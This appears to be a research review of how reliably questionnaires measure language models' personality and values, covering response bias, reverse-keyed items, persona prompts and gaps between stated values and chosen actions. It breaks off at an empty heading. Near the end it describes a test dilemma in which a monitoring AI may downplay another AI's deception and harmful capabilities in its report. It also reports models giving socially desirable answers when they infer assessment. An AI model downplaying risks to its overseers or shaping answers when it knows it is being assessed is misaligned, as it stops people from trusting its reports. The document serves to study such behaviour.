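On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, a model might have a forward mean of 4.0 and a reverse mean of 3.6. Its trait estimate is then 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 and its bias is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8. The model agrees with most statements, but its anxiety estimate is only slightly above the midpoint. With the same answers, a questionnaire made only of the forward items would have given it a score of 4.0, which makes it look anxious. One made only of the reverse-keyed items would have given it 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, which makes it look calm.

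The equations also provide a test of whether a group of respondents differs mainly in the trait or in bias. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance between the forward and reverse means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation between the two means is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in bias. With enough items, the share of the systematic differences that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is here the Pearson correlation between the two means.

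| Trait | Correlation, 56 models | 95% interval, models | Correlation, 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | 0.58 to 0.83 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | 0.45 to 0.77 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | 0.69 to 0.88 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | 0.42 to 0.75 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | 0.51 to 0.80 | −0.82 |

These correlations imply that bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Without the five models that gave the same answer to every item, the correlations fall to between +0.55 and +0.74, but bias still accounts for more than three quarters of the variation between models. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the panel includes several sizes of the same model family.

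A respondent who misreads reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed also appears biased under this model. If the respondent's trait level is 4, both means are 4, and the equations give a trait of 3 and a bias of 1. Language models often handle negation badly, so Meyer and colleagues repeated the personality analysis without the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation. The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, so misread negations cannot explain much of the result.

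### What the bias share leaves open

The 81–90% is the share of the differences between models that comes from bias. If all models were highly and equally conscientious, none of the differences would come from the trait, and the share of bias would be 100%. *AI Psychometrics*, an earlier study that gave models a Big Five questionnaire and a test of darker traits such as narcissism, describes the personality profiles of its six English-language models as surprisingly similar.

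Some models also score far from the midpoint on scales with reverse-keyed items. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness over 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory, compared with a human mean of 3.55. That inventory has reverse-keyed items for every trait, so a model could not reach 4.69 by giving the same high answer to every item. Meyer and colleagues found that their models clustered near the trait midpoint, but 46 of the 56 were openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their results are strong evidence that these inventories rank models poorly, but weaker evidence that a particular large model's profile is meaningless.

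More capable models have slightly less bias. Among the open models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini from spring 2026, were less biased than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism.

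How the commercial models compare with people depends on which human figure is used. The models matched the median person's bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and had roughly twice the median person's bias on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also use the bias of the average human, which removes noise from individual answers, and by this standard even the best models fall outside the human range. But averaging also cancels out people's opposite tendencies to answer high or low, so the median person is the fairer comparison for a single model.

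Some models lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias does not look like simple agreeableness towards the user. Each model's lean is fairly stable within a questionnaire but less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks. Meyer and colleagues do not know what causes the bias.

### Why consistent answers can mislead

Researchers often take high internal reliability, such as a high alpha, as a sign that a questionnaire works on models. The response model shows why this can go wrong. After the usual recoding of reverse-keyed items, two items with the same keying share both the trait and the bias, so their covariance is the sum of the two variances. For two items with opposite keying, the bias variance is subtracted. In a long questionnaire with a proportion *p* of reverse-keyed items, the average covariance between items is therefore about

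σ²(trait) + (1 − 2p)² σ²(bias).

Suppose bias makes up 85% of the systematic variance. In units of that variance, the average covariance for the same models with the same traits is 1.00 with no reverse-keyed items, 0.36 if a quarter of the items are reverse-keyed, and 0.15 if half are.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across their 29 instruments. In models, the proportion of reverse-keyed items in an instrument correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between its items, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which a psychologist would normally call good or excellent. On balanced instruments, it was around zero or below. The relation held under all ten ways they queried the models, including one that showed the models the preceding items and one that reversed the order of the answer options.

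Choice tasks have the same weakness. When a model chooses between a safe and a risky lottery, it may prefer whichever is labelled B. A researcher can detect this only if the risky lottery is sometimes A and sometimes B. The models' bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality inventory. One choice task is hard to interpret, however, because the risky option changed position when the gamble switched between gains and losses. A model that is cautious about gains but takes risks to avoid losses would appear to have a position bias on this task.

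### What this means for the PVQ

The PVQ appears to have no reverse-keyed items, since each portrait describes someone who cares about the value being measured. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) used the revised 57-item version and averaged the three answers for each value without recoding any. The forward-reverse test therefore cannot be run on the standard PVQ, and a high alpha on it could reflect either values or bias.

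Centring offers some protection against bias. If the bias is equal across items, it shifts each score and the average by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes it. Such a bias also leaves the order of the values unchanged, even without centring. This is an inference from the response model, which Meyer and colleagues did not test on the PVQ. They did find that the bias is fairly stable within a questionnaire, which supports the assumption that it is roughly equal across items.

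Centring does not fully remove a bias that pushes answers past the end of the scale. Suppose a model's unbiased ratings on the PVQ's six-point scale would be 5.5 for benevolence, 4 for security and 2.5 for power, and the bias adds 1.5 to each. Benevolence should rise to 7 but stops at 6, while the others rise to 5.5 and 4. The centred scores should be +1.5, 0 and −1.5, but they come out as +0.8, +0.3 and −1.2. The order stays the same, but the gap between benevolence and security shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5.

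Centring also cannot remove a distortion that differs from item to item. If the model's answers on benevolence rise by one point for a reason unrelated to its priorities, and its answers on power do not, the centred profile will show a stronger preference for benevolence.

Meyer and colleagues propose a remedy that might suit the PVQ, although nobody had tested it when they wrote. A researcher would reverse the answer scale on half of the items, so that "very much like me" comes first on some and last on others. This would separate a preference for one end of the scale from a response to the content, and the portraits could stay as they are.

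### Desirable answers and claims to an inner life

Social desirability is the most obvious distortion that varies by item. Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that models shift their Big Five answers towards the socially desirable end when they can infer that they are being assessed. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* recounts this finding for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, with more bias in newer models. Those models are now several generations old, but the GPT-5 profile above has the same general shape, with scores above the human average on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and below it on neuroticism (2.11 against 3.04).

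Reverse-keyed items do not catch socially desirable answering. A model that answers this way will agree that it helps others and disagree that it insults them, as a kind respondent would. In Meyer and colleagues' equations, desirable answering therefore counts as trait. If all models do it to the same degree, it does not add to the differences between them, so the 81–90% figure does not measure how strong it is.

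On the PVQ, giving socially desirable answers would presumably raise a model's benevolence score and lower its power score. People also rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so a model that gave only socially desirable answers would produce a profile that looks typically human.

A second distortion concerns how readily a model describes itself as having experiences. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, 50 models answered 45 human questionnaires on subjects including personality, values, emotion regulation and well-being. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component explained 47.1% of the variance. If the scores were unrelated, the largest component would explain roughly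 8% by chance. Questionnaires on different subjects, such as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty, each had a correlation with the first component above 0.9 in absolute value.

To find out what the component represents, the researchers compared neutral prompts with prompts that told the model to answer as a typical human. Models disagreed more under the neutral prompt on items about topics such as mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave more weight to items on which the human prompt reduced disagreement correlated at 0.86 with the component. This would be expected if models differ in their willingness to claim experiences as their own but agree about what people experience.

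Three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, also rated the content of the items. Models high on the component tended to endorse items about inner life and to reject socially desirable ones. Desirability had the larger association (a standardised coefficient of −0.41, compared with 0.23 for inner life). Together, the six rated properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component. The component may also include the bias that Meyer and colleagues describe, since the analysis did not separate forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

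If claims to experience also affect PVQ answers, hedonism is an obvious value to check, because its items are about enjoying oneself. A model trained not to claim feelings might reject these items even if it doesn't give pleasure a low priority when advising users. Centring would not remove the resulting low score.

### Models answering as particular people

Many researchers use models to stand in for survey respondents, so the models' answers can be compared directly with those of the people they are supposed to imitate. In the preprint *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (October 2026) gave models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, including age, education and position, and asked them to answer 68 questions about work as those employees. Thirteen of the questions were reverse-keyed. The audit covers 47 text-generating models and 14 "decision models", which return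 a probability for each point on the rating scale instead of text.

| Property of the answers | 263 employees | Median of 47 text-generating models |
|---|---|---|
| Share at either end of the scale | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Share at the midpoint | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Spread of answers to an item, relative to people | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Forward mean minus reverse mean | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Average correlation between items | 0.22 | 0.36 |

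The models kept closer to the middle of the scale than people did. They agreed less with forward items and more with reverse-keyed ones, and these two shifts largely cancelled. On an index that averages them, the median text-generating model was only 0.21 human standard deviations more inclined to agree than the employees. The directional bias that dominates Meyer and colleagues' results is much weaker here. The difference could come from the assigned profiles, the choice of models or having each model answer all 68 items in one reply, but comparing the two studies does not show which. In both studies, models distinguished less sharply than people between a statement and its opposite.

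Compression towards the middle affects a value profile differently from a uniform lean. It shrinks the centred scores and, if it is strong enough, leaves neighbouring values tied. Dividing each profile by its own spread would undo a uniform compression, but not one that affects some items more than others.

Most decision models agreed with statements more than people did, often mainly on the reverse-keyed items. Microsoft-Decision-1 was the most extreme. Its average for "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.86 for the employees. It treated most negated statements as if they were worded positively. Misreading is the better explanation for this model's answers, whereas Meyer and colleagues checked for misreading in their panel and found little sign of it.

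GPT-6 Luna was the only model in the audit available both as a text generator and as a decision model. It was more inclined to agree than the employees by 0.53 human standard deviations as a text generator and by 1.48 as a decision model. As a decision model, it also reproduced the human pattern of correlations between items less well. The prompts and sampling settings differed too, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not confirm that both services run the same underlying model. With those reservations, changing the instrument made the model look like a different respondent on the same items.

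The same probabilities can lead to different conclusions, depending on how researchers turn them into answers. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew each answer at random from a decision model's probabilities, the spread of answers came close to the human one, but the correlations between items weakened because drawing each item separately discards much of what links one person's answers. When they rounded the expected score instead, more of the correlations remained, but the answers bunched together. A researcher who chose the method after seeing the results could determine whether the model appears to resemble humans in its spread of answers or in its correlations.

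On an overall index of similarity to the human sample, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor in 8 of 10 product lines, and in 5 of them the drop was larger than the sampling noise. Training that favours moderate answers is one possible cause, but the study did not test this. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had to correct the scoring of reverse-keyed items in their earlier audit, which had reversed the people's answers but not the models'. The correction changed the ranking of the models.

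### Human-like values under some prompts

Rozen and colleagues provide the main evidence that models' answers to a values questionnaire can be structured like human answers. They gave the 57-item PVQ to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and presented all the items at once. Each model answered about 300 times under each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

Rozen and colleagues then compared the correlations among the 19 narrower values in the models' answers with those in the answers of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Multidimensional scaling turns a table of correlations into a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. For people, this map is roughly Schwartz's circle. They rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the remaining squared distances between the two, so a perfect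 match would give 0.

| Prompt | Added instruction | Mismatch with people, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Names | Answer as a person with a given title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic | Answer as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Generated persona | Answer as a character the model has described | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | Answer as a person with one stated value, such as obeying all rules | 0.10 to 0.23 |

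The prompts matter because a correlation requires respondents who differ. With the basic prompt, the 300 runs are nearly the same respondent repeated 300 times, especially at temperature 0, so any correlations among the values come mostly from small random changes. The value anchor creates respondents whose priorities span the whole circle.

The instruction mentions only one value, but it affected the answers on all of them. Values next to the anchor on the circle also rose, those opposite fell, and the average scores roughly followed a sine wave around the circle. An instruction to be someone who protects nature, for example, also implied how that person would rate power or tolerance. Response bias cannot produce this pattern, because a uniform lean would add the same amount to the covariance of every pair of values and so would not bring neighbours closer together than opposites.

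This shows that the models can use what they have learned about how people's values fit together, but not that a model's own values fit together this way when no one assigns it a character. Rozen and colleagues conclude from answers to the basic prompt that language models cannot be treated as individuals with coherent value priorities. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Meyer and colleagues surveyed 56 models in their default state, while Rozen and colleagues surveyed characters played by one model at a time.

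Rozen and colleagues also compared the average order of the values with the human order. The rank correlation was above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, although it was very low for GPT-4 with the basic prompt. High agreement is less impressive because a model that simply gave socially desirable answers would also tend towards this order. The average order also hides ties. When GPT-4 answered under assigned names at a temperature of 0, six of the 19 values had the same average score, presumably because the model gave all six its highest rating. The questionnaire therefore could not show which of them it put first.

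### Whether human tests apply to models at all

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop AI-specific tests. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

Psychologists calibrate a questionnaire on a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, and the link between its items and the trait they measure may not hold for respondents outside that population, such as language models. The trait itself may also not apply to models, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives.

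The first part is testable. A common model of a questionnaire item is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the trait, αᵢ is the item's baseline and λᵢ, its loading, says how strongly the answer depends on the trait. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if respondents with the same trait level give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. If the loadings differ between people and models, equal scores need not mean equal traits. The correlations that Meyer and colleagues found are hard to reconcile with invariance, since forward and reverse means move in opposite directions in people and together in models.

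Sühr and colleagues also object that many studies could hardly have produced a negative result. A human-like average on the Big Five is weak evidence, because human averages lie close to the midpoint (between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale in one reference sample). On a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward and reverse-scored items, a model that answers 4 to everything averages 3, because its 4s on the reverse-scored items are recoded as 2s. If the model's average had been unusual, the researchers could have interpreted it as a different personality rather than as a negative result.

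Serapio-García and colleagues are more optimistic. They reported that personality inventories can give reliable and valid measurements in some models, and that the measured personality affects the text these models write. Meyer and colleagues want researchers to recheck such results using reverse-keyed items, but they also warn against concluding that models have no stable dispositions, since items such as "I like to go to parties" may be the wrong way to look for them. Ye and colleagues treat a construct only as a pattern in responses, but this approach still requires evidence that the pattern recurs outside the questionnaire.

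Much of this dispute depends on how a researcher intends to use the score. Saying that a model is more benevolent than the average person requires measurement invariance between models and people. Ranking models by benevolence requires invariance between models, which Sühr and colleagues also doubt because developers train them on different data. Predicting one model's behavior requires neither. A questionnaire that measured something quite different in models than in people could still be useful for prediction if changes in a model's scores reliably accompanied changes in its choices.

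## Questionnaire scores and chosen actions

A questionnaire score helps predict a model's actions if the model tends to pick actions that express the values it rated highly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models with the PVQ-40 and a large set of everyday dilemmas. Their study is a preprint, but it has the unusual advantage that people also completed both instruments.

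### Dilemmas with one action per value

The dilemmas come from 3,000 Reddit posts by people who wanted advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions for every post, one for each Schwartz value. Huang and colleagues divided each post's 20 actions into five multiple-choice questions, each with four options representing different values. When two experts tried to pick out the action for a named value in 50 of the questions, they were right 91.3% of the time.

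In one post, a separated parent is upset that the other parent plans to take their three-year-old son to a new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle. The options are to insist on being consulted about plans like this, to propose a meeting about the co-parenting agreement, to focus on the son's enjoyment, or to remind the other parent of the family's traditions. The last option clearly stands for tradition, and the first probably for power.

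A model's choice profile is the share of questions in which it picked each value's action, minus the 10% expected from random answers. Each value is on offer in only two of the five questions about a post, so no value's share can exceed 40%. For the PVQ-40, the researchers ran each of five prompts ten times, shuffled the items on every run and centred the scores. Five models came from American developers and five from Chinese ones. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

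The human sample consisted of 55 people born and living in the United States, of whom 47 passed enough attention checks to be included. Each person filled in the PVQ-40 and then answered about 107 of the scenario questions. Five questions appeared twice with the options in a different order, and people gave the same answer 69.4% of the time.

### Agreement between models and between methods

| Comparison | Correlation |
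|---|---|
| One model with another, PVQ-40 | Above 0.85, except for Gemini (0.70 on average) |
| One model with another, choices | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Average model with average person, PVQ-40 | 0.91 |
| Average model with average person, choices | 0.99 |
| PVQ-40 with choices, models | 0.32 |
| PVQ-40 with choices, people | 0.41 |

The models' questionnaire profiles closely resemble one another, and so do their choices, but a model's questionnaire profile matches its own choices poorly. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the result depends more on the method than on which model is tested.

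Huang and colleagues interpret the last two rows as a "knowledge-action gap" that models share with people. The figures appear to be correlations between average profiles over the ten values. If so, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.39 to 0.79 for the models and −0.30 to 0.83 for the people, which are too wide to distinguish the models' 0.32 from the people's 0.41.

The correlation between the two instruments was also bound to be similar in both groups, because the average model and the average person have almost identical choice profiles and very similar questionnaire profiles.

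The low human figure is more likely to come from differences in how sensible the actions are than from random noise, because averaging over 47 people removes most of the noise. The average profiles of Israeli students on Schwartz's two questionnaires correlated at 0.95. In the bouncy castle example, a meeting about the co-parenting agreement is sensible whether one cares most about security, benevolence or self-direction. If the actions written for some values are usually more sensible than those written for others, models and people will both choose them more often, and the choice profile will partly reflect the quality of the options.

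Models' failure to recognise the values in the options explains little of the gap between their questionnaire scores and their chosen actions. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked for the action that best reflected it, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell slightly when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who holds the value. The largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini on achievement.

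Gemini also provides a small test of whether questionnaire scores predict differences between models' choices. Its choices correlated with those of the other models at 0.99 or above, even though its questionnaire profile was the most unusual of the ten. The small remaining differences between models might still follow the questionnaire scores, but they leave very little variation for any questionnaire to predict.

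People varied much more, with correlations between pairs of participants ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this spread is noise, because a person's choice profile is based on about 107 answers to a random sample of questions, whereas most models answered all 15,000 questions under five prompts. The models would therefore look more alike than the people even if their underlying priorities varied just as much.

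### How much the wording matters

Huang and colleagues had five models rewrite the prompt for each task, then measured how much the resulting profiles differed. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the mean, was 9.3% for the PVQ-40 and 2.5% for the choices. They also gave the models a validated Chinese translation of the PVQ-40, and each model's English and Chinese profiles had a correlation between 0.954 and 0.991. They tested the choices only in English. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 or 1.0 did not significantly change the choice profiles of the four models they checked.

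The difference between 9.3% and 2.5% suggests that self-reports depend more on wording than choices do, but the PVQ prompts also differed more in meaning than the choice prompts did. Four of the five choice prompts ask for the "most appropriate" action or response, and the fifth asks for the single best one. One PVQ prompt tells the model to answer from "personal feelings or subjective experiences", while another asks how it generally tends to respond to users' prompts, and a model could reasonably answer these differently. The choice profile also averages over thousands of questions, so a new prompt could change many individual choices without changing the profile much.

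### Agreeing with a value and choosing against it

Hua Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared models' statements and choices one value at a time. They used the 56 individual values behind Schwartz's ten, such as "loyal" and "wealth", in 132 contexts that combine 12 countries with 11 topics. For each value in each context, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Two experts had chosen the prompt for generating the actions from eight versions by comparing sample outputs. Afterwards, 27 people from nine of the countries checked 90 of the actions.

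Hua Shen and colleagues then gave seven models two tasks in separate queries. In the first, for example, they told a model to suppose it was from Nigeria and asked how strongly it agreed with a value in the context of health. In the second, the model chose between the two actions for that value. They averaged the answers over eight prompts per task, reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree", and compared the results from the two tasks.

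Their main measure is the F1 score, with "disagree" as the category of interest:

F1 = 2B / (2B + M),

where *B* is the number of cases in which the model rejects the value in both tasks, and *M* is the number of mismatches. Cases in which the model accepts the value in both tasks do not enter the formula. Suppose a model has 15 mismatches in 100 cases. If it rejects the value twice in 10 of the others, F1 is 20/35 = 0.57. If it does so in only 5, F1 is 10/25 = 0.40, although the number of mismatches is the same. With "agree" as the category of interest, F1 would be 0.91 in both examples.

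| Model | Mismatches | F1, average over countries | Agreed, chose against | Disagreed, chose in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.49 | 626 | 427 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 0.43 | 802 | 284 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 0.41 | 903 | 203 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.56 | 415 | 729 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1% | 0.46 | 497 | 695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 16.3% | 0.51 | 789 | 413 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2% | 0.18 | 36 | 1,385 |

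GPT-4o-mini has the best F1, but three other models have fewer mismatches. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that F1 tends to be low here because models agree with 70–80% of the values. The mismatch rate is easier to interpret. The observed rate of 14–19% is at most about half the 37.5% expected from a model that rejected a random 25% of the values in each task. The models' statements therefore help predict their choices, though this is easy to miss because the paper describes the gaps as "alarming".

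When questionnaire answers and actions didn't match, Claude Sonnet 4 had mostly agreed with a value and then chosen against it. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo instead disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Its F1 score implies that it chose the action against the value in only about 3% of all cases. This looks more like a habit of picking the action that expresses any given value than a set of priorities.

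Hua Shen and colleagues put both answers on a common scale and took the absolute difference to find the largest gaps. For GPT-4o-mini, the values with pronounced gaps included "independent", "choosing own goals" and "moderate". The gap for "choosing own goals" was the largest of all in the Philippines but small in the United States. Several models had lower F1 scores in African and Asian contexts. Llama scored 0.52 for France and 0.30 for Uganda, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. These regional differences may partly reflect how often the models rejected values in each context, since F1 depends on that as well as on the mismatches.

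Some mismatches probably occur because the actions don't express the intended stance well. In one case, a model playing someone from India disagreed with "social power" at work, then chose to make decisions for the team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. Ordinary managers do these things, so one could choose this action without wanting dominance. The human annotators judged that 88% of the sampled actions correctly expressed the intended stance. If errors occur independently, about 23% of the pairs contain at least one faulty action, which is more than the share of mismatches. Using the experts' figure of 93%, the share of such pairs would be 14%. A faulty action doesn't always produce a mismatch, but the measured gap is small enough for such errors to matter.

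The results on prompt wording also differ from those of Huang and colleagues. Across the eight prompts, the most common answer made up 91–98% of a model's answers about its values and 89–94% of its choices. Answers about values varied less than choices in six of the seven models. These percentages are based on individual answers, while Huang and colleagues used profiles averaged over many questions. Whether self-reports are more sensitive to wording than choices seems to depend on the prompts and on whether one measures individual answers or averaged profiles.

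### Choosing from a list

Both studies describe the selected options as the model's actions or "enacted" values, but the model only returns a letter or a short answer, which has no consequences. The same is true of the donation task that Kovač and colleagues used and of AIRiskDilemmas, a set of dilemmas about risky AI behaviour. These choices are evidence of what a model selects when a researcher asks it to choose. An AI agent with access to a company's email might act differently, because it would have to notice that a decision was needed and think of the options itself.

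Questionnaire scores and chosen actions can also differ because the questions do. The PVQ asks respondents what they are like, while Huang and colleagues' prompts ask which action is most appropriate for somebody else. A person who loves excitement may well advise a stranger with two children and no savings to keep a secure job, and that advice would not contradict the person's questionnaire score. Hua Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by describing actions in the first person, but in both tasks the model plays a person from a given country, so the results may be weak evidence of how it answers without a role. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's stated values with advice the model writes itself, rather than with actions chosen from a list.

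### Personality and other dispositions

Similar gaps appear in studies of personality traits. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, along with tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score strongly but hardly affected its sycophancy. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the instruments more closely by turning each questionnaire statement into advice-seeking scenarios, which three people checked. All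 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios on which people disagreed. This comparison is weakened by the fact that the midpoint of a rating scale is not equivalent to half of a set of scenarios. Stronger evidence of a gap is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive or more empathetic advice than others.

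A broad personality questionnaire may be the wrong instrument for predicting one specific behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about the behaviour itself, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. They then correlated the answers with behaviour across different settings of each model. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40, excluding an implicit bias test for which they expected a negative correlation. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks.

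Much of this agreement disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. In nine of the 11 models, the overall correlation was no longer reliably above zero. Self-reports on sycophancy stayed fairly similar between the two arrangements (0.59), but behaviour did not (−0.02), so the questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour. Users will not have given the model a questionnaire first, so a researcher who wants to predict what it will do for them needs to use separate conversations.

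### Whether people show the same gap

People's answers about themselves also predict their behaviour imperfectly. Kocielnik and colleagues cite studies of people in which correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20, and those between intentions and behaviour are about 0.47. The human figures come from comparing people with one another, whereas the figures Kocielnik and colleagues report for models come from comparing one model under different settings, so similar numbers do not show that models are as consistent as people.

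Among these studies, only Huang and colleagues tested both people and models on both tasks. Hua Shen and colleagues did not test people on either task, Han and colleagues took their human expectations from earlier research, and the people in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study chose actions without rating themselves. But in Huang and colleagues' study, the people completed the PVQ-40 and the scenarios one after the other and could remember how they had described themselves, while the models received each query separately. If people try to be consistent with their earlier answers, this would have raised the correlation between their questionnaire scores and their chosen actions.

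A better test would correlate each person's questionnaire profile with their choice profile, then compare a model's correlation with the spread of correlations across people. It would also have to allow for noise, since people changed their answer to about three in ten of the repeated questions. Huang and colleagues collected the necessary answers, but the 0.41 figure appears to describe only the group averages. Their data therefore give no good reason to think that the gap is wider in models than in people, but are too imprecise to show that it is the same.

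Even gaps of the same size could have different causes. If training pushes all models towards the same advice, it could weaken the link between their values and choices, much as Bardi and Schwartz think social norms do in people. The near-identical choices of the ten models fit this explanation. But the average person's choices were almost the same as the models', so the quality of the options could explain the pattern equally well. Researchers could test the two explanations by writing several actions for each value, having people rate how sensible each action is, and offering the models only options with similar ratings.

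## Stated value rankings and choices in dilemmas

The PVQ lets a respondent rate every value highly, whereas a choice between two actions forces it to favour some values over others. This difference in format could explain part of the gap between questionnaire answers and choices. The LitmusValues procedure in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the same 16 values twice, using choices both times. For the stated ranking, a model chooses between two named values, such as privacy and care. For the revealed ranking, it chooses between two actions in a concrete dilemma, and the researchers infer which values it favoured.

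### Two rankings of sixteen values

The 16 values come from the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models, Claude's constitution and the Model Spec. They include truthfulness, privacy, care, protection, justice, freedom, professionalism and creativity, but not power, hedonism or tradition, which are in Schwartz's circle. Since the developers want their models to uphold all 16, every comparison is between two desirable values.

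For the stated ranking, Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare every pair of values in both orders. They used five wordings, such as "Which is more important to uphold", which made 1,200 questions. For the revealed ranking, they built a set of dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten dilemmas from each of 1,040 yes-or-no questions about risky AI behaviour, and the team drew 3,000 of these dilemmas at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the values that support each action. Two people checked the labels for 150 dilemmas and rated how much the values supported the action, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5.

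In one dilemma, an AI system is monitoring another AI that may be deceiving people and developing harmful capabilities. Shutting down the second AI immediately would disrupt healthcare for vulnerable patients. The monitor can downplay the risks in its report, which is labelled with the values of care and protection, or report them accurately, which is labelled with protection, professionalism and truthfulness.

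If a model chooses to report accurately, the values behind that action beat the values behind the other. Chiu and colleagues combine these results using Elo ratings, which come from chess. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, set out the formulas. When truthfulness (T) meets care (C), the expected score of truthfulness is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_C − R_T)/400)),

where R is a value's current rating. The new rating of truthfulness is R_T + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps.

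Suppose both values start at 1,000, about the average of the published ratings, and K is 16, a usual setting for experienced chess players. Each value's expected score is 0.5, so if truthfulness wins the first dilemma, it rises to 1,008 and care drops to 992. If care wins the next one, it gains slightly more than 8 points because it had the lower rating, and finishes at 1,000.4, with truthfulness at 999.6. Each value has won once, but care is ahead because its win came second.

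Such order effects matter most when two competitors are nearly equal. In simulations of 1,000 matches, Boubdir and colleagues found that ratings from a single ordering of the matches were unstable when each side won about half the time. Averaging over 100 shuffles of the same results made the ratings much more stable.

In LitmusValues, some models' values have nearly equal ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings run from 853 for creativity to 1,168 for privacy, which implies it would favour privacy over creativity 86% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings run only from about 970 to 1,041, so it would favour its top value over its bottom one about 60% of the time. Ranking the values from 1 to 16 hides this difference, and many of Gemini's neighbouring ranks are close to ties.

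The ratings also depend on which values appear together. In the monitoring dilemma, they count a win for professionalism even if the model chose solely because it should not lie. Protection supports both actions, so either choice counts as both a win and a loss for it. In its written reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended reporting accurately and then finding other ways to provide the healthcare, but the ratings record only a loss for care.

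### Agreement between the rankings

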